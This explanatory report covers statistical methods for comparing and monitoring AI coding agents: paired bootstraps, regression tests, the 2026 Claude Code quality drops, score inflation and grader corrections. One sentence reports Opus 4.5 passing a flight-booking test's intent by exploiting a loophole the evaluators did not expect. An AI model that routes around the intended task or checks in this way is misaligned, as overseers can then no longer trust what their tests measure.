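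Suppose two models have the variances above and each attempts 20 bugs five times. If they attempted different bugs, the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.133. If they attempt the same bugs and their success rates have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 0.099. The evaluator would need about 36 bugs per model to reach 0.099 with separate sets.

Jiang and colleagues' results show the benefit of paired comparison. GPT-5.5 was clearly better than GPT-5.2-Codex on this kind of bug, with a paired difference in coverage of 10.5 points (interval 6.3 to 15.1). The models' separate 95% intervals, 63.1% to 76.7% for GPT-5.5 and 51.7% to 67.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex, overlap, which could make the models look indistinguishable. The harness effect for GPT-5.2-Codex is also clear when paired, at 9.6 points (interval 5.2 to 14.4).

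They calculated these intervals with a bootstrap, which uses repeated random draws from the data to estimate how much a result would vary:

1. Average each model's runs on each bug, so that every bug has one score per model.
2. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each bug.
3. Draw 120 bugs at random from the 120, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
4. Repeat the third step 10,000 times.
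5. Sort the 10,000 averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

It is important to draw whole bugs rather than individual runs, because five runs on one bug tend to succeed or fail together and so contain less information than single runs on five bugs. Treating the 100 runs on 20 bugs above as independent would give a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.094 for one model, and an interval little more than half as wide as it should be. In one reading test that Miller examined, ignoring such groups made the standard error a third of its correct size. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired comparisons and repeated runs correctly.

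Bugs from the same project may also resemble each other. To check whether their results depended on one project, Jiang and colleagues left out each of the 11 projects in turn and recalculated GPT-5.4's coverage. It never changed by more than 2.1 points. With only a handful of bugs, a bootstrap isn't reliable, and it is more honest to report the number of successes for each model on each bug.

Comparing many models also makes chance results more likely. Seven models form 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally good, about one pair would appear to differ significantly at the 5% level. Vrdoljak and colleagues used Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. By this standard, Opus 5.5 was better than five of the other six models in ExpertCrowd-SWE. Its 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra has a paired interval from 1.4 points behind to 9.7 points ahead, so the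 evaluation doesn't establish which of the two is better.

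## Rerunning the evaluation on each new version

Rerunning a frozen task after each update can show that a new model finds a bug the old one couldn't, or that the agent has become worse.

The bug has to be hard for the evaluation to show much improvement. If the old model already finds it 95% of the time, a better one can gain at most 5 percentage points. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review startup that was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's coding tests allowed only one attempt and didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

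To notice a decline, the team needs a bug that the agent already finds reliably. An agent that normally succeeds 95% of the time will fail three or more of five runs by chance only about once in 900 tests, so that result is a clear warning of a decline. An agent that normally succeeds half the time will get the same result in half of its tests. If the agent never finds the bug, the test can't show a decline.

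### The Claude Code quality drops

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product, including the bug that kept clearing old reasoning:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn after a long pause | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
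| New length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The API, through which other software calls the models, was unaffected, so an outside team testing the same models through it with its own harness would have seen no change.

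InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the internal evaluations caught none of the three. That is slightly unfair in the case of reasoning effort, because Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. The company accepted the loss in exchange for faster responses, but misjudged how much users would mind.

An evaluation that starts a fresh session and runs without a break never creates the long pause that triggered the clearing bug, no matter how many tasks it includes. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

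The system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more. These limits passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The limits had gone live on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a before-and-after comparison of the product could have missed the harm if the better model made up for the worse prompt.

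Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to release risky changes gradually.

### What a small fixed set misses

A 3% loss is almost impossible to detect with one bug. If it means a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 runs of each version, by the formula in the previous section.

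The loss may also be concentrated in a few kinds of task. In ordinary software, engineers can choose the tests that exercise the code they changed. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that engineers can't directly tell from a change to an agent which benchmark questions it will affect. A team therefore can't be sure that the bug it tests with is among them.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed regression set and on a fresh set of different cases. A team with known bugs could draw the fresh set from recent incidents. *CASPER* (2026) favours judging regressions on groups of related cases, because one failure may be noise and an overall average can hide a problem in one group. For example, a team could group its concurrency bugs and check whether the new version does worse on them.

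A change can show up in token counts but not in pass rates. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes asking the model the same 78 questions every day through a fixed version of Claude Code. Accuracy over three ten-day periods was 58.4%, 59.2% and 57.1%. The differences didn't meet the threshold NinjaHawk had set in advance, and the test could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more.

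NinjaHawk also deliberately lowered the reasoning effort from high to medium, the same change Anthropic had made to Claude Code's default. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points, with a standard error of 3.9, so the fall could easily have been noise. Output tokens fell by 26%. A drop in tokens is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that quality has fallen, since a model can also become more concise.

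The questions came from science, mathematics and general-knowledge tests, so the results provide little evidence about debugging. A test that always uses the same version of Claude Code also can't detect faults in later releases. A team that wants to monitor the product its engineers use should also test the current public version.

NinjaHawk chose questions that the model sometimes got wrong, which seems to contradict the advice to monitor with reliable bugs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, likewise recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a small model ten times on about 12,000 questions and found that the results for nearly half of them never changed. The other questions accounted for more than 85% of the changes in results when they tested two altered versions of the model.

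The choice of bugs to rerun depends on the size of the decline the test is meant to detect. A slight, general decline appears first on borderline tasks, which the agent completes only some of the time, but detecting it takes many such tasks. A few bugs that earlier versions reliably fixed are enough to reveal a serious fault.

### A procedure for each rerun

1. **Record every version.** Note the exact model, harness, container and grader, along with the reasoning effort and the system prompt. The model's name isn't enough, as the Claude Code changes show.
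2. **Rerun the old model beside the new one.** Use the same machines in the same week. If the old model also scores lower than it did last time, the cause is probably something the two share. If the model and the harness have both changed, test all four combinations.
3. **Set the alarm rule in advance.** Write down the number of runs, the result that will trigger an alarm, and what to do if the result is unclear.
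4. **Read the transcripts before blaming the model.** Make the same checks as for the trial runs. Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking test because, as Anthropic explains, it had found a loophole that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

Anthropic's training material recommends running the evaluations on a schedule and after any change to the agent's configuration files. Scheduled runs can catch changes that the model's provider makes without notice.

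After moving to new machines or a new harness, the team should first check that it can reproduce an old result. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 to validate its setup.

### When 16 passes become 11

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for a regression test: pass, fail and inconclusive. A fail requires a drop in performance that is both statistically significant and larger than a minimum size the team chooses. The minimum prevents alarms over differences too small to matter.

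If the old model passes 16 of 20 runs and the new one passes 11, the pass rate has fallen by 25 points, but a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.18. The data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a fall of about 50 points, so the result is inconclusive.

The team needs more runs, and it could have planned for them with a rule like this:

- Raise the alarm immediately if p is below 0.01.
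- Otherwise, if the pass rate has fallen by at least 15 points, run each model 40 more times. Raise the alarm if p is below 0.04 across all 60 runs.

The two thresholds add up to 0.05, so the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% even though the team looks at the data twice. In the example, the team would run the extra 80 attempts while reading the transcripts of the new model's nine failed attempts. If the pass rates stayed the same, the totals would be 48 of 60 and 33 of 60, with a p-value of about 0.006. The team should then delay the update or go back to the old version.

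If the new model instead succeeded in 41 of 60 runs, p would be about 0.2. That wouldn't prove the new model is as good as the old one, because its success rate could still have fallen by more than 20 percentage points. The team could release the update to a few users first, or pay for more runs under a new rule.

Having many earlier runs of the old model makes the test more sensitive. If the old model had passed 80% of hundreds of runs under the same conditions, an equally good new model would pass 11 or fewer of 20 runs only about 1% of the time.

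Small declines remain expensive to detect. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall takes about 100 runs per scenario, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run. That is probably too few runs, since the formula in the previous section gives about 200 runs of each version for a fall from 90% to 80%. He reports that a test that checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough needed 78% fewer runs. His experiments cost about 3 cents per run, so the saving may be different for agents that debug large codebases.

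A team with many bugs can combine them in one test. Kübler and colleagues count only the items on which the old and new versions disagree. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Suppose each version attempts every bug once, and the old version alone solves nine bugs while the new version alone solves two. If the versions were equally good, the probability of a split at least this bad for the new version would be 67/2,048, or about 3.3%.

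Testing each bug separately would produce more false alarms, as comparing many pairs of models does. Some results normally change even when the model doesn't. When Kübler and colleagues reran a model or moved it to different hardware, 1.3% to 2.8% of the results changed. Liu and Han's repeated runs showed that coding agents vary more.

### Why scores rise

Scores on a frozen set of tasks usually rise over time, and not always because models have become better at debugging. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Copied fixes probably explain less than half of this 57-point rise, since Opus 4.8 lost only 14 points when Cursor restricted access to fixes it could copy.

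Memorization may explain some of the rest. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both added footnotes about memorization to their own scores on this benchmark. Flawed tasks make scores near the top even harder to interpret.

An evaluator can use other evidence to tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Real improvement | The new model also does better on fresh private bugs, and its diagnoses are correct |
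| Contamination | The new model does better on old public bugs but not on fresh ones of similar difficulty |
| Leakage | The transcripts show the agent finding the fix, and the score falls when it works offline |
| A changed harness or grader | The old model's score rises too when the team reruns it |
| Saturation | Strong models have similar scores, and most of their remaining failures are on the same few tasks |

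Broken tasks are one possible reason for scores to level off well below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it. OpenAI investigated by auditing the tasks its model kept failing, which is a sensible response to any plateau.

Models' scores can also bunch together well below the ceiling. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports the same models' scores on an old and a new version of its coding benchmark. Six of them scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the old version and between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third place among the six to last. Readers can use these results to relate the two versions, but they can't tell whether the old version overrated any model, because the new one has larger tasks and stricter standards.

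### Retiring a bug and correcting its grader

A bug should move from the capability set to the monitoring set when several new models find it in, say, at least 19 of 20 runs and explain it correctly. The team then needs a harder bug for comparing models. It should test at least one generation of models on both bugs before it stops using the old bug for comparisons.

If a model remembers the fix, the bug is unsuitable for either set, because the agent could keep passing after its ability to debug had declined. The team should also retire a bug if the software no longer runs or the task has flaws the team can't repair.

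Graders need corrections too, and a correction can make an agent appear to have improved. *Task Versioning*, from Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks, requires a new version number whenever a change to the scoring, data or prompt could affect results. Each change also needs an entry in a public log.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses made-up scores to illustrate the problem. GPT-4o scores 90.9% on one version of a benchmark, and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on the next, which allows more time per task. The guide suggests running either the old model on the new version or the new model on the old version. In the example, GPT-4o scores 92.0% on the new version, which reduces the gap from 4.6 points to 3.5.

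If only the grader has changed, the team can regrade saved patches and diagnoses without rerunning the agents. It should regrade every model's work and publish the old and new scores together. A change to the bug report, tools or time limit requires new runs because it could change what the agent does.

Suppose the first grader for the idle-session bug checked that `session.trim` was `False` and produced the 16 and 11 passes above. The transcripts might show that five of the new model's failed patches correctly recomputed the flag on every turn. A corrected grader would raise the new model's total to 16. If none of the old model's four failures had the same cause, the apparent decline would disappear.

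The team should avoid switching graders in the middle of a comparison. Among 80 reviewed questions, NinjaHawk found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 questions that were ambiguous. It left the set unchanged and separately calculated how much those questions affected the result. To correct the grader permanently, the team can finish the current comparison with the old grader, then regrade the saved work with the new one and use it from the next rerun on.
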